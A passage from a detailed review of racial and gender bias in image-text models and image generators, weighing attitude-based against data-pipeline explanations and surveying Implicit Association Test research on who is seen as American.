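Across the 36 comparisons in the table, 29 go in the direction that the attitude explanation predicts, four show no significant difference and three go the other way. All three reversals come from SLIP, as do three of the four null results. In SLIP, the in-group words lay closer to Latina/o faces than to White ones, and the equal-treatment phrase lay closer to White faces than to Asian or Black ones. The remaining null result is CLIP's We/They score for White and Black faces, which was almost exactly zero. (One of SLIP's null results, for Black faces and the immigrant phrase, is no embarrassment to the attitude explanation, since Americans generally see Black Americans as native to the country.)

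Wolfe and Caliskan expected CLIP to reflect society better than SLIP because it was trained on far more data. That is reasonable, but of the other models, only SLIP was trained on data that CLIP had not helped to select. If the associations came from an attitude common among Americans, they should appear in any large collection of captioned photographs, including Flickr's. The White/Asian pattern does, in every test except equal treatment, but the other results depend on the model.

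The smaller effects also depend on how the test measures similarity. In many models, the embeddings cluster in a narrow region, so a few directions dominate every cosine similarity. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) rescaled the embeddings of seven text models to even out these directions, then repeated ten standard association tests. More than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance, and some effects increased while others decreased. They did not test image-text models, so their work doesn't overturn any figure in the table, but it does make a d of 0.28 for patriotism weak evidence for a conclusion. BLIP's answers don't rely on cosine similarity, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

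### Repetitions on newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the "American" tests on current models. The finding holds for particular versions of CLIP and BLIP and, less consistently, SLIP, all from 2021 or 2022, and may or may not hold for today's models.

*Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models* by Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) comes closest to repeating this work, though it covers older models, including BLIP's successor, BLIP-2. They matched faces to phrases such as "a person from China" and recorded the closest country for each face. BLIP-2 matched 67% of White faces to the United States and 80% of Black faces to the Democratic Republic of Congo. This resembles the earlier association of "American" with White, but the study could not show whether BLIP-2 would treat Asian people as American, because each racial group had its own list of countries and the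 United States was on the lists for White and Black faces only. Population frequency predicts the match between White faces and the United States just as well, since the United States has more White residents than any other country on the White list. But it does not predict the match between Black faces and the Democratic Republic of Congo, because Nigeria, on the same list, has about twice as many people.

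The match between White faces and the United States also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Madasu and colleagues added an adjective, as in "a smart person from" each country, BLIP-2 most often matched White faces with Ukraine. With "creative" the most common match was Germany, and with "talented" it was the United Kingdom. Of the 12 adjectives they tried, only "criminal" produced the United States. If the model had a settled association between White people and America, the match should have held with adjectives such as "honest".

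Recent audits of image generators show strong racial defaults but did not test the word "American". In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) prompted Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for "a person", "someone" and two similar subjects. DeepFace labelled 96.4% of the 3,200 faces White, and it labelled none of Gemini's 1,600 faces Black. Many of Gemini's faces had medium skin tones, so DeepFace may have labelled too many of them White, but a large skew surely remains. A generator like this would draw Americans as White even if it had learned nothing about nationality. A proper repeat of the 2022 portrait experiment would have to compare "an American person" with "a person" and with other nationalities, which the original did not do.

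Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, came closer to the question of belonging by asking three generators for people from particular American places, as well as people with particular jobs and surnames. All three drew too few Black people compared with census figures. Google's Imagen 4 Fast produced only 172 faces classed as Black in about 15,000 pictures, and drew far too many White people for "a person from Baltimore", a city where most residents are Black. These results fit the attitude explanation. Yet Stable Diffusion 3.5 also drew too few White people, and too many Asian people as chief executives and actors, so if the attitude comes from the culture, something in how that model was made has outweighed it.

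Commercial systems may rewrite a prompt before generating the image, which also complicates the results of nationality prompts. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked two such systems for people of 206 nationalities doing everyday things, and 28.4% of the pictures showed traditional dress. One system had often added the word "traditional" to the prompt, so the association between nationality and traditional dress was at least partly in the rewritten text.

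Stories written by text-only models give some support to the attitude explanation. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) examined stories that language models wrote from prompts such as one about "an American social worker". The most common stereotype for Asian, Latina/o and Middle Eastern characters was the perpetual foreigner, who remains an outsider because of their background. One character, Priya, has to adjust to "American work culture". The prompts already identified these characters as American, so the models did not need to infer anyone's nationality from a face.

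Two other studies examined whether such associations carry over into use and how much they vary between models. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) used the Chicago faces to compare association scores with the words and pictures that three image-text models retrieved. The average correlation was 0.83, though some agreement is unsurprising because both measures came from the same embeddings. A companion study, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025), ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models. The results matched known human associations in 79% of cases, and the choice of training data predicted the strength of the bias better than any other feature of a model. Both studies measured how pleasant or unpleasant a group's associations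 were, and neither tested which groups the models associate with being American.

Wolfe and Caliskan did not examine the training data, so they could not trace the link between "American" and White to actual captions. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did examine training data, for other words, in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*. When they used CLIP to search a set of faces balanced by race and gender for "terrorist", it returned mostly Middle Eastern men, and they found the same skew in a large image-text collection used to train CLIP models. In the training data, the attitude and frequency explanations overlap, because a model can learn an attitude only from how often people pair certain words with certain pictures.

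## The view that the skew comes from captions, image supply and sampling

The pipeline explanation starts from the fact that a model can learn only the frequencies in its training photographs and captions, which can differ from those in the population. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the training frequencies may already reflect their attitudes.

### Who appears in online images

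Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, compared the gender balance of online pictures with that of the workforce. In August 2020 they collected the top 100 Google Images results for each of 3,495 social categories, including occupations such as "doctor" and roles such as "neighbour". Three people labelled the gender of each face. The researchers then scored each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men).

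Across the 685 occupations matched to US labour statistics, the average score was 0.08 in the workforce and 0.15 in the images, which means the average occupation was 54% male and its images were 57.5% male. That 3.5-point difference is far too small to explain why 96% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of engineers showed men, although an average can hide larger errors for individual occupations.

The same study measured gender associations in Google News text, which averaged zero for these occupations. Images were also more strongly gendered than text for both male and female categories. This comparison is less reliable than the one with the workforce because text scores are not proportions. Guilbeault and colleagues had to rescale them to match the image scores, though the result held with other scaling methods.

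Guilbeault and colleagues also asked 2,500 people which gender they expected in each category. Across 2,986 categories, the images were more male than people expected by only 0.025, or just over one percentage point. Online images seem to match people's expectations about as well as they match the workforce, though the two comparisons cover different lists. This makes it hard to treat image supply and stereotypes as competing explanations. The pictures came mostly from personal blogs, followed by businesses, news sites and stock-photo agencies, and the researchers suspect that a preference for familiar, prototypical examples affects what these sources publish.

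Pictures also influence expectations. In an experiment, 423 Americans looked up occupations on Google and then rated the gender they associated with each. Those who searched for images gave more strongly gendered ratings than those who searched for news text. The average rating for "model", for example, was −0.32 after text searches and −0.62 after image searches. A generator may therefore agree with public opinion because both derive from the same pictures, not because opinion came first.

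The size of the gender gap also depends on the search engine. *Representativeness and face-ism* compared Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex and found fewer women than men in results for "person", with the largest gaps on Bing and Yandex. But developers usually build training collections from web crawls, which don't rank images as search engines do. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) examined one of these collections and found that about 42% of the people detected were men and 35% were women, so men were 55% of the people with a clear gender. There were about four times as many White people as Black people, the next largest group, but more than half of the people had no clear race label.

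### What captions leave out

*Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) defines reporting bias as the gap between what exists and what people mention. The gap is large even for objects. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) examined 500 photographs in which annotators had labelled nearly everything. The average photograph contained 8.04 main objects, but the average caption mentioned 2.7 of them.

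Collecting more captions of the same kind would not fill such gaps. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that models trained on public image-text collections did poorly at reasoning that depends on information caption writers usually omit. Changing the annotators' instructions changed what they wrote, so omissions depend partly on the task, and a missing word is weak evidence of the writer's opinions.

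Marking is reporting bias about the groups people belong to. The idea comes from linguistics, where "lioness" is the marked form and "lion" the unmarked one. Linguists have long disagreed about its cause. According to *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022), Greenberg treated marking as a consequence of how often a form occurs, while Waugh connected it with marginalised social groups. Their disagreement closely resembles the one between the frequency and attitude explanations.

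Wolfe and Caliskan tested CLIP for marking, using a set of 86,744 portraits that they balanced by race, gender or age as each test required. For each portrait, CLIP scored the label "a photo of a person" against labels that named a race. The plain label scored highest for 47.9% of White people, under 17% of Middle Eastern people and 5% or less of every other group. When the alternatives named a gender, it scored highest for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. The race and gender figures aren't comparable, because the plain label had seven alternatives in the race test and two in the gender test. By age, the plain label scored highest for 58% of people in their thirties but under 7% of those over 70.

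Population figures explain these results poorly, since women are about half of humanity and White people are a minority. The makeup of English-language web photographs fits better, because men and White people are the largest groups in LAION-400M. But social standing would predict the same pattern. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so Wolfe and Caliskan could not check how often the captions mentioned each group.

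Caption writers also add information that is not in the picture. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) examined COCO, a collection of photographs that paid annotators captioned for research. Annotators often gave a gender to people whose gender was not visible, and seemed to choose "man" much more often than "woman". They may have guessed "man" because most people in the collection were men, or because of something in the scene. Either way, a model trained on the captions could learn to connect a setting with men from photographs where nobody is identifiable as a man.

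### How marking inflates measured amplification

Preethi Seshadri, Sameer Singh and Yanai Elazar examined what marking does to comparisons between a generator and its training data in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. For each of 62 occupations, they sampled 500 training images whose captions named the occupation. They then generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a mechanic". They used CLIP to label gender, discarded uncertain cases and calculated

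A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training images. Suppose women are 30% of the training images for some occupation and 20% of the generated ones. The generated set is 30 points from an even split and the training set is 20 points from it, so A is 10 points of amplification. A negative value means that the generator is less skewed than its data.

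The average was 12.57 points when the researchers used any caption that named the occupation. But almost 60% of those captions stated a gender, and none of the prompts did. The captions also stated gender more often for female mechanics (68%) than for male ones (30%).

At those rates, if 20 of 100 photographs of mechanics showed women, the captions would leave out gender for about 6 of the women and 56 of the men. Women would then appear in only about 10% of the photographs captioned simply "mechanic". A generator that had learned accurately from those plain captions would draw about 10% of its mechanics as women, and anyone comparing its output with the whole collection would conclude that it had halved women's share.

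Seshadri and colleagues therefore narrowed the comparison to training captions that resembled the prompts:

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those that state no gender | 8.66 |
| Those worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |

The generated pictures were the same in every row, and only the training images they were compared with changed. About two thirds of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing plain prompts with training captions that differed from them. When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates the amplification, because many of the captions stated a gender. For captions that stated no gender, amplification was 2.05 points.

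With these results, the generator's output appears closer to its training data but no closer to the makeup of the workforce. The prompt's wording also had an effect that neither baseline explains. With both restrictions, amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Portraits of attorneys mostly showed men, while pictures of attorneys "at work" mostly showed women.

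The formula also misses reversals. If an occupation were 60% female in the training images and 40% female in the generated ones, A would be zero, even though the majority had switched from women to men. Seshadri and colleagues excluded occupations where this happened, so their averages can't show whether captions explain why a generator draws mostly men for a mostly female occupation, as Stable Diffusion appears to do for social workers. They also didn't retrain the generator on rewritten captions, which would directly test whether marking causes the skew.

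### Words and people in LAION-400M

Seshadri and colleagues worked with samples from 62 occupations, while Girrbach and colleagues labelled people throughout LAION-400M. An object detector drew boxes around 277 million people, and the researchers kept the 200 million boxes that were at least 30 pixels on each side. Three image-text models labelled the gender of the people in a sample of 3 million boxes. The researchers trained a smaller classifier on the cases where the models gave the same label, then used it to label the whole collection. The classifier matched the models' consensus on 97.2% of test images, and it matched human labels on 95% of images in one other collection and 90% in another.

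For race, they first searched the captions for countries and other terms connected with each group, then followed the same procedure. On 648 images, the classifier agreed with two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Agreement was only moderate in both cases, because people often differ over what race a stranger appears to be.

The researchers then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of the matching images with its share of the whole collection. Middle Eastern people's share of the matching images was 206% higher, or about three times their share of the collection. Black people's share was 51% higher and men's was 57% higher, while the shares of White and East Asian people were both 22% lower.

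A model that links Middle Eastern faces with crime may be accurately reproducing frequencies in its training data. But these are frequencies of published pictures and words, not of crimes committed by people in each group. Middle Eastern faces will appear with crime-related words more often if news agencies photograph the region mostly during wars and attacks, or if caption writers mention crime more readily when the person pictured is Middle Eastern. Because real events, editors' choices and prejudice can all affect the same frequency, showing that a model learned an association from co-occurrence doesn't rule out the attitude explanation.

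The 206% figure warrants caution. A caption with a crime word may describe a victim, a police officer or an actor. The race classifier was also trained on images whose captions contained regional terms, so it may rely on dress common in news photographs from the region. That would make the link appear stronger.

Girrbach and colleagues studied how much of this reaches the models in the case of gender. For more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated women's share of the training images whose captions contained the word. They then measured how much closer each word lay to women's photographs than to men's in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. In one CLIP model, a straight line fitted to the training shares accounted for 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation in gender associations, depending on the test photographs used. For two early versions of Stable Diffusion,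 the figures were 64% and 63%.

This is the best evidence that the gender skew in these models follows their training data. It does not show that the data caused 60% to 70% of the bias, because the study compared existing models and did not train new ones on altered data. The correlation also leaves open whether a generator exaggerates the skew in its data. The fit with training data is no closer than the fit with the workforce in some earlier audits. The correlation here was 0.80 for Stable Diffusion, while Naik and Nushi found 0.87 with US labour figures. The first figure covers thousands of categories and the second covers 43 occupations, so we can't tell from them which baseline predicts the pictures better without testing both on the same occupations.

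The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the chosen words with people who were not White. This leaves a serious gap in the strongest evidence for the role of training data, which does not yet cover the link between "American" and White faces, the strongest example of the attitude explanation.

### Choosing and filtering the training set

Developers discard much of the data they collect, and their filters can remove some groups more than others. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) cite the example of CC3M, a collection of about 3 million image-text pairs. Its makers removed anything named fewer than 100 times, which may have cut content about minorities.

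Ghate and colleagues studied 131 CLIP models and compared other training sets with CC12M, whose makers had replaced people's names with the word "person". Models trained on OpenAI's or LAION's data had association effect sizes about 0.35 and 0.33 higher, respectively, than models trained on CC12M. The difference was 0.61 for data that a neural network had filtered to improve performance. Model size, training set size and architecture had no significant effect. Ghate and colleagues suspect that replacing names helped keep CC12M's scores low, but they did not test this separately.

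The comparison doesn't show that filtering for quality makes models more prejudiced. The scores combined tests about race, gender and age with tests of whether flowers seem more pleasant than insects, and musical instruments more pleasant than weapons. Models that performed better on other tasks also had stronger associations on those harmless tests. Some of the extra "bias" from filtered data may be better learning of ordinary associations.

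Adding data has no consistent effect either. Al Sahili and colleagues compared two models with the larger image encoder, one trained on 400 million LAION pairs and the other on 2 billion. On plain portraits, the larger training set increased the relative gap between men and women in crime-related labels from 218% to 265%. On photographs of people in settings such as offices, it reduced the gap from 310% to 124%.

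Generated pictures are now part of the image supply, so each generation of models could exaggerate the skew of the last. Chen and colleagues simulated this by replacing between 20% and 100% of the images in CC3M with Stable Diffusion pictures made from the same captions, then training new CLIP-style models. Bias rose on some measures and fell on others. They suggest that the original photographs may already have had a similar skew, or that the new models learned less about demographic groups because faces in the generated pictures were blurred. Their training set was about 130 times smaller than CLIP's, so the result may not hold at full scale.

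### Guidance and sampling steps

Two people can get different proportions of men from the same trained generator if they choose different settings. One such setting is the guidance scale. At each step, the generator makes one prediction using the prompt and another using a blank prompt, and the guidance scale controls how much it exaggerates the difference between them. Kim and colleagues found that raising the scale moved ordinary generators further towards the majority group. Models that developers had corrected for bias also drifted from their targets when the scale changed.

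The idealised formula behind guidance shows why the blank prompt matters. Let r₀ be the ratio of men to women in pictures from a blank prompt, and r₁ the ratio for the user's prompt at scale 1, which adds no extra guidance. If the pictures differ only in gender, the ratio at scale w is

r₀ × (r₁ / r₀)^w

In the earlier example of an imaginary workforce, r₀ was 1, so the male majority among engineers grew with w. If a blank prompt gives the same male majority as "engineer" does, then r₁ / r₀ is 1 and guidance doesn't change that majority. Kim and colleagues observed that amplification was smaller when the two skews were similar. Their correction uses this fact by shifting the blank prompt, without changing the trained model.

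Under the formula, guidance can also reverse a majority. Suppose a blank prompt gives two women for every man, and an occupation would be 60% female without extra guidance. The ratios of men to women are then 0.5 and 0.67, so at w = 3 the result is about 1.19 men per woman, or 54% men. This might contribute to the results for social workers. Testing it would require counting the men and women the same generator draws from a blank prompt and from the occupation prompt at scale 1.

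Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, varied the sampling settings while leaving the trained models unchanged. In small models trained on deliberately skewed collections of faces and coloured digits, low guidance could make the output less skewed than the training data, and high guidance made it more skewed. In Stable Diffusion, they varied the number of denoising steps rather than guidance, using the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". Men's share of the images rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased. The skew kept growing well after image quality had stopped improving.

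This experiment confirms a central prediction of the pipeline explanation, since only a sampling setting changed. But the change was small, with women falling from about 5% of the lawyers to about 1%. Men were a large majority even at the most favourable setting. The number of steps can worsen this skew, but something earlier must have produced most of it.

Researchers who report a generator's bias at a single setting may therefore miss part of it. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, propose reporting the largest gap across a range of guidance scales, with the same starting noise at each one. Even with 100 pictures at each of five scales, their formula gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points at 95% confidence. The margin is deliberately cautious, but an audit of that size could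 easily miss a moderate effect.

### Prompt rewriting

Companies that offer image generators can also change the user's prompt before the model receives it. In July 2022, OpenAI announced that DALL-E 2 would draw a more diverse range of people when a prompt such as "firefighter" left out race and gender. It made this change in the system around the model, so later pictures partly reflect company policy. Rewriting can also add stereotypes, as when the system in Alsudais's study inserted "traditional" into prompts about nationality. The best-known case of prompt rewriting is Google's Gemini, which drew implausibly diverse historical figures in 2024.

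Rewriting prompts can hide what a model has learned. A generator might draw women as 3% of engineers. If a company adds "female" or "male", with equal probability, to 80% of the prompts, and the generator follows these words, about 41% of its engineers will be women. A generator without a rewriter could produce the same figure after learning from far more balanced photographs. In Contreras's audit, Amazon's Nova Canvas stayed closer to an even split than the US workforce in both male-typed and female-typed jobs. This might be due to its training data, a rewriter or something else.

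In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), four annotators labeled pictures that DALL-E 3 and Google's Imagen 4 made from baseline and controlled prompts. If a service rewrites both kinds of prompt, a comparison like this still measures the model and the rewriter together. To separate them, researchers need to see the rewritten prompts or run the model without the company's software, which is possible with open generators such as Stable Diffusion.

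## What association tests measure in people

Researchers adapted the association tests for models from tests on people. Psychologists have argued for more than two decades over whether a person's score reflects their attitude toward a group or only which things they have often encountered together, and the same question applies to the tests for models.

### How the Implicit Association Test works

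The psychologists Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998. In the version about nationality, a volunteer sorts pictures as fast as possible using two keys. They first practise on faces, pressing one key for Asian and the other for White, and then on symbols such as flags and monuments, which are either American or foreign. The program then mixes faces and symbols, with one key for White faces and American symbols and the other for Asian faces and foreign symbols. Later it swaps the keys for the faces, so that Asian faces share a key with American symbols. Some volunteers do the two arrangements in the opposite order, because whichever comes first tends to be easier.

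Someone who links "American" with White people should be slower after the swap. The usual score, D, measures how much slower:

D = (mean time when Asian faces share a key with American symbols − mean time when White faces do) / standard deviation of all the response times in both arrangements

If a volunteer averages 900 milliseconds in the first case and 750 in the second, and the standard deviation is 300, D is 0.5. Scores run from −2 to 2, and zero means the volunteer was equally fast in both cases. The score alone can't show whether a D of 0.5 comes from a strong link between White faces and American symbols, a strong link between Asian faces and foreign symbols, or some of each.

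The embedding test has the same form, but it divides by the variation across photographs, whereas the IAT divides by the variation in one person's response times. A D of 0.5 in a person and a d of 0.5 in a model are therefore different quantities, and only their directions can be compared.

### Six studies of who seems American

In *American = White?*, Devos and Banaji (2005) first asked volunteers directly about their views, and the volunteers strongly endorsed equal treatment for all ethnic groups. Yet when 135 students rated how American each group was on a seven-point scale, they rated White Americans above Black Americans and Black Americans above Asian Americans, according to *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results*. The instructions had told them to think only of citizens who were born and lived in the United States. People therefore openly express part of the association between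 being American and being White.

The other five studies measured automatic associations. Volunteers paired American symbols more easily with White faces than with Asian or Black ones, even though they knew that everyone pictured was American. In the third and fourth studies, volunteers' stated views and response speeds showed opposite patterns. For example, they rated Black track-and-field athletes as more American than White ones, but still found it easier to pair White athletes with "American".

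In the fifth study, Asian Americans also linked "American" more with White people than with their own group. Black Americans linked it equally with Black and White faces but less with Asian faces, according to PsyPost's *The psychological link between whiteness and Americanness begins in childhood*.

Devos and Banaji also checked whether the effect just reflected a preference for White people. Their Asian American volunteers showed an automatic preference for Asian people but still linked "American" with White people. White volunteers' link between White people and "American" was much stronger than their preference for White people. Both groups identified equally strongly as American. A stronger ethnic identity went with a stronger American identity among White volunteers (a correlation of 0.40), but not among Asian Americans (0.00). The significance level reported for the 0.40 implies only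 about 35 to 40 White volunteers, so these correlations are rough.

### White Europeans and Asian Americans

Devos and Banaji also found that volunteers paired American symbols more easily with the names of White Europeans than with the names of Asian Americans. Devos and Debbie Ma later made the same comparison with just two film stars, Kate Winslet and Lucy Liu. Volunteers found it easier to link Winslet with "American", even though they knew that she is not American and that Liu is (described in Devos, Huynh and Banaji, 2011, in *Implicit Self and Identity*).

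The frequency explanation is much harder to defend for the comparison between Asian Americans and Europeans than for the one with White Americans. In the latter, a defender can say that White faces are a reasonable cue because most Americans are White. But all of the Asian Americans were American and none of the Europeans were, so anyone using the right base rate for these people would have associated the Asian Americans more strongly with being American.

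But volunteers may not have used what they knew about each person. Someone can sort names by ethnicity without thinking about nationality, and may rely on a habit formed elsewhere. *Whites Are Granted the American Identity More Swiftly than Asians* describes the effect as an automatic accessibility bias, meaning the pairing comes to mind first and a person may then correct it. Such a habit could come from how often people see the pairing, but it is unlikely to come from daily life, since most Asian people living in the United States are citizens too. Films and news reports are a more plausible source, because they may show Asian faces mainly in stories about other countries.

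Indigenous peoples provide another test, because immigration cannot explain why anyone would see them as foreign. Devos, Huynh and Banaji report that Americans still link "American" less with Native Americans than with White Americans. In New Zealand, Chris Sibley and James Liu found that people linked the country about equally with Māori and with New Zealanders of European descent, although Māori were only about 15% of the population. If these associations followed group size, the link would have been much stronger for New Zealanders of European descent. Native Americans are a much smaller share of their country's population than Māori are, so unfamiliarity may account for some of the difference between the two countries, but the place of Māori language and symbols in New Zealand's national life seems at least as likely a cause.

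The link also affects how people imagine faces. Kunst, Dovidio and Dotsch found in *White Look-Alikes* that White Americans pictured immigrants as Whiter if they had adopted American culture. This doesn't rule out frequency as an explanation, since volunteers may have believed that European immigrants adopt the culture more readily, but that belief would itself be a stereotype about who belongs.

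### When the local population changes

Population does affect how strongly people associate "American" with White people. In *Temporal Fluctuations in Context Ethnic Diversity Over Three Decades* (2021), Devos, Sadler and colleagues compared census figures from 1980 to 2010 with the IAT scores of 152,011 people in 226 American metropolitan areas. These volunteers had taken the test on Project Implicit, a public website, between 2011 and 2017. The association was weaker in areas where the Asian American share of the population had grown faster.

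The frequency explanation predicts this result, because people who see more Asian Americans around them should find it easier to pair Asian faces with American symbols. But in the same areas, people linked "American" with White people more strongly when asked directly. The automatic link was also stronger where ethnic integration was rising at an increasing rate. A count of residents can't by itself explain why the two measures moved in opposite directions, but a sense of threat might. Wolfe and Caliskan cite Felix Danbold and Yuen Huo's finding that White Americans who feared losing their status as the typical Americans were less supportive of diversity.

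The study compared areas rather than following individuals, so the trend could partly reflect who moved in or out. Even if exposure fully explains the trend, that would not contradict the comparison with White Europeans, because exposure can weaken an association that it did not create on its own.

### Personal attitude or knowledge of the culture

Most of the debate over the Implicit Association Test (IAT) has concerned race and liking rather than nationality. In 2001, Andrew Karpinski and James Hilton proposed that IAT scores reflect the associations people have been exposed to, whether or not they agree with them. In one of their experiments, volunteers' stated preferences predicted whether they chose an apple or a candy bar, but their IAT scores did not. In another, seeing a long series of word pairs that linked old or young people with good or bad things changed volunteers' IAT scores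 but not their stated attitudes.

Devine (1989) distinguished knowing a stereotype from believing it, and in 2004 Michael Olson and Russell Fazio tried to build that distinction into the Implicit Association Test (IAT). They replaced the labels "pleasant" and "unpleasant" with "I like" and "I don't like", and stopped telling volunteers when they had made an error. On this version, white volunteers showed less racial bias, and scores matched stated attitudes and intentions more closely. Brian Nosek and Jeffrey Hansen replied in 2008 that the new labels might simply prompt people to think about their stated opinions. They also found that people's beliefs about their culture's views only weakly predicted their IAT scores.

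Results from Black volunteers on Project Implicit are easier to explain by cultural knowledge than by personal liking. Devos, Huynh and Banaji report that these volunteers said they strongly preferred Black Americans (an effect size of 0.93), but their average IAT score showed almost no preference (0.05). White volunteers preferred White Americans on both measures, with effect sizes of 0.55 when asked and 1.00 on the IAT. If the test measured only personal liking, the Black volunteers' stated preference should have shown up in their IAT scores. Devos, Huynh and Banaji accept that culture shapes the scores, but deny that cultural and personal knowledge can be cleanly separated. In their view, Black volunteers have absorbed society's low ranking of their group, and it is now part of their own automatic responses.

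Hal Arkes and Philip Tetlock raised a different objection in a 2004 paper that asked whether the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson would "fail" the IAT. They argued that a score might reflect awareness of a common stereotype, feelings such as sympathy and shame, or a rational response to real differences between groups. Banaji, Nosek and Greenwald answered that their critics were relying on an old definition of prejudice as open hostility, and that people's automatic associations could affect how they treat others even when they don't endorse those associations. Their answer gives a reason to consider the scores important, but it does not settle where the associations came from.

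The simplest version of the frequency objection is that people respond faster to whatever they have seen more often. Dasgupta, McGhee and colleagues (2000) tested this with photographs of Black and White people who were equally unfamiliar to the volunteers. The volunteers still showed a preference for White people, even after the researchers adjusted statistically for familiarity. This rules out familiarity with the particular faces as the explanation, but the preference could still come from a lifetime of seeing one group paired with more positive things than the other.

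Associating a group with a nationality is also different from liking the group. Amodio and Devine (2006) found that racial stereotypes and racial evaluations on the IAT were largely independent. Evaluations predicted how far White volunteers sat from a Black partner, while stereotypes predicted how well they expected the partner to do on particular tasks. Kurdi, Okura and colleagues, in *Cognitive underpinnings and ecological correlates of implicit bias against non-Americans*, found the same separation for nationality. People who more strongly linked White with American and Asian with foreign were only slightly more likely to link American with good and foreign with bad (a correlation of 0.15). The two tests used different categories as well as different words, which may have lowered the correlation.

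### The bias of crowds

Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg proposed another interpretation in 2017, that the IAT mostly measures how strongly a person's surroundings bring an association to mind at that moment. Individual scores are unstable. A 2020 review by Greenwald and Calvin Lai put the average correlation between a first and a second test at about 0.50. Yet the average for a county or a country hardly changes from year to year. In this interpretation, the averages are stable because they reflect the place, even as different people move through it.

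Paul Connor and Ellen Evers objected in 2020 that noisy measurements of stable attitudes would produce the same pattern. Suppose, for example, that true county averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, and individual scores vary around their county's average with a standard deviation of 0.40. Real differences between counties then account for under 2% of the variation in individual scores. If researchers average 500 people per county, the standard deviation of the random variation in each average falls to 0.40/√500, or about 0.018, and county differences account for nearly 90% of the variation in the averages. The averages would therefore be stable whether the bias lay in people or in places.

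Another result from Kurdi and colleagues seems to fit Payne's account well. Among individuals, the strength of the link between White and American did not predict views on immigration policy. Across counties, the average strength did predict the share of votes against immigrants in 18 ballot initiatives (standardised coefficient 0.24), while stated stereotypes did not. Connor and Evers's objection applies here too, because averaging could have revealed a real relationship that noise hid among individuals. The individual analysis also used survey answers as its outcome, while the county analysis used actual votes.

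### Which reading applies to a model

A model trained on images and text has nothing that corresponds to the label "I like", because it has been exposed to pairings but has no separate opinions with which to accept or reject them. Karpinski and Hilton's reading, which is controversial as an account of people, therefore describes CLIP almost exactly. Payne's reading also applies well to models, because a model trained on millions of people's captions is more like a county than a resident. A Black American's sense of belonging can counteract the wider culture's view, whereas a model averages over everyone who posts, giving more weight to those who post more.

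Wolfe and Caliskan found that models reproduce the link between White and American that the IAT measures in people. If IAT scores themselves reflect exposure, this match is not evidence that the models picked up anyone's personal opinion.

Even so, the model may not have learned population frequencies, because people's exposure includes films, news, advertisements and the remarks of others, all of which depend on what people choose to show and say. The comparison with White Europeans illustrates the difference, since counting the people involved would not produce that result. The pattern in a model can fairly be called an "attitude" only in the sense of a shared idea of who belongs, which an individual caption writer may not hold.

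### How accurate stereotypes are

The frequency and attitude explanations make similar predictions wherever people's beliefs about groups are correct. To test those beliefs, researchers ask people to estimate, for example, the share of women in an occupation, and compare the answers with official figures. Lee Jussim, a psychologist who has reviewed this research for decades, counts an answer within 10 percentage points as accurate and argues that people's beliefs about groups are often correct. In 2015, he, Jarret Crawford and Rachel Rubinstein wrote that stereotype accuracy is among the largest and best replicated findings in social psychology.

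*The White Ceiling Heuristic and the Underestimation of Asian-American Income* summarises more than 20 such studies, on subjects including race, sex, occupation and nationality. Accuracy was high for the beliefs of a group taken together and moderately high for individuals. The paper also reports an exception, in which volunteers thought Asian Americans had a lower median income than White Americans, although it is higher. In 2005 Antonio Terracciano and colleagues found almost no relationship between stereotypes of national character and personality measurements from 49 cultures.

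Critics object that averaging can make a group look more accurate than anyone in it. If half of a sample thinks that women are 6% of engineers and the other half thinks 26%, the average matches the American figure of 16%, but everyone is wrong by 10 points. High correlations can also coexist with large errors, as they did for image generators. And many stereotypes aren't estimates. Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian pointed out in 2017 that people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although very few mosquitoes do. Someone who says that "engineers are men" may be expressing a view about what kind of person suits the job, and the percentage of engineers who are men can't confirm that view.

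Jussim's evidence is good for beliefs that have a clear numerical answer, and beliefs about women's share of an occupation are among the best examples. That supports the objection that stereotypes could explain why image generators' output correlates highly with the workforce. The evidence has little bearing on who seems American. The students who rated groups on the seven-point scale were thinking only of American citizens, so their ratings could not reflect differences in citizenship.

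### How people exaggerate real differences

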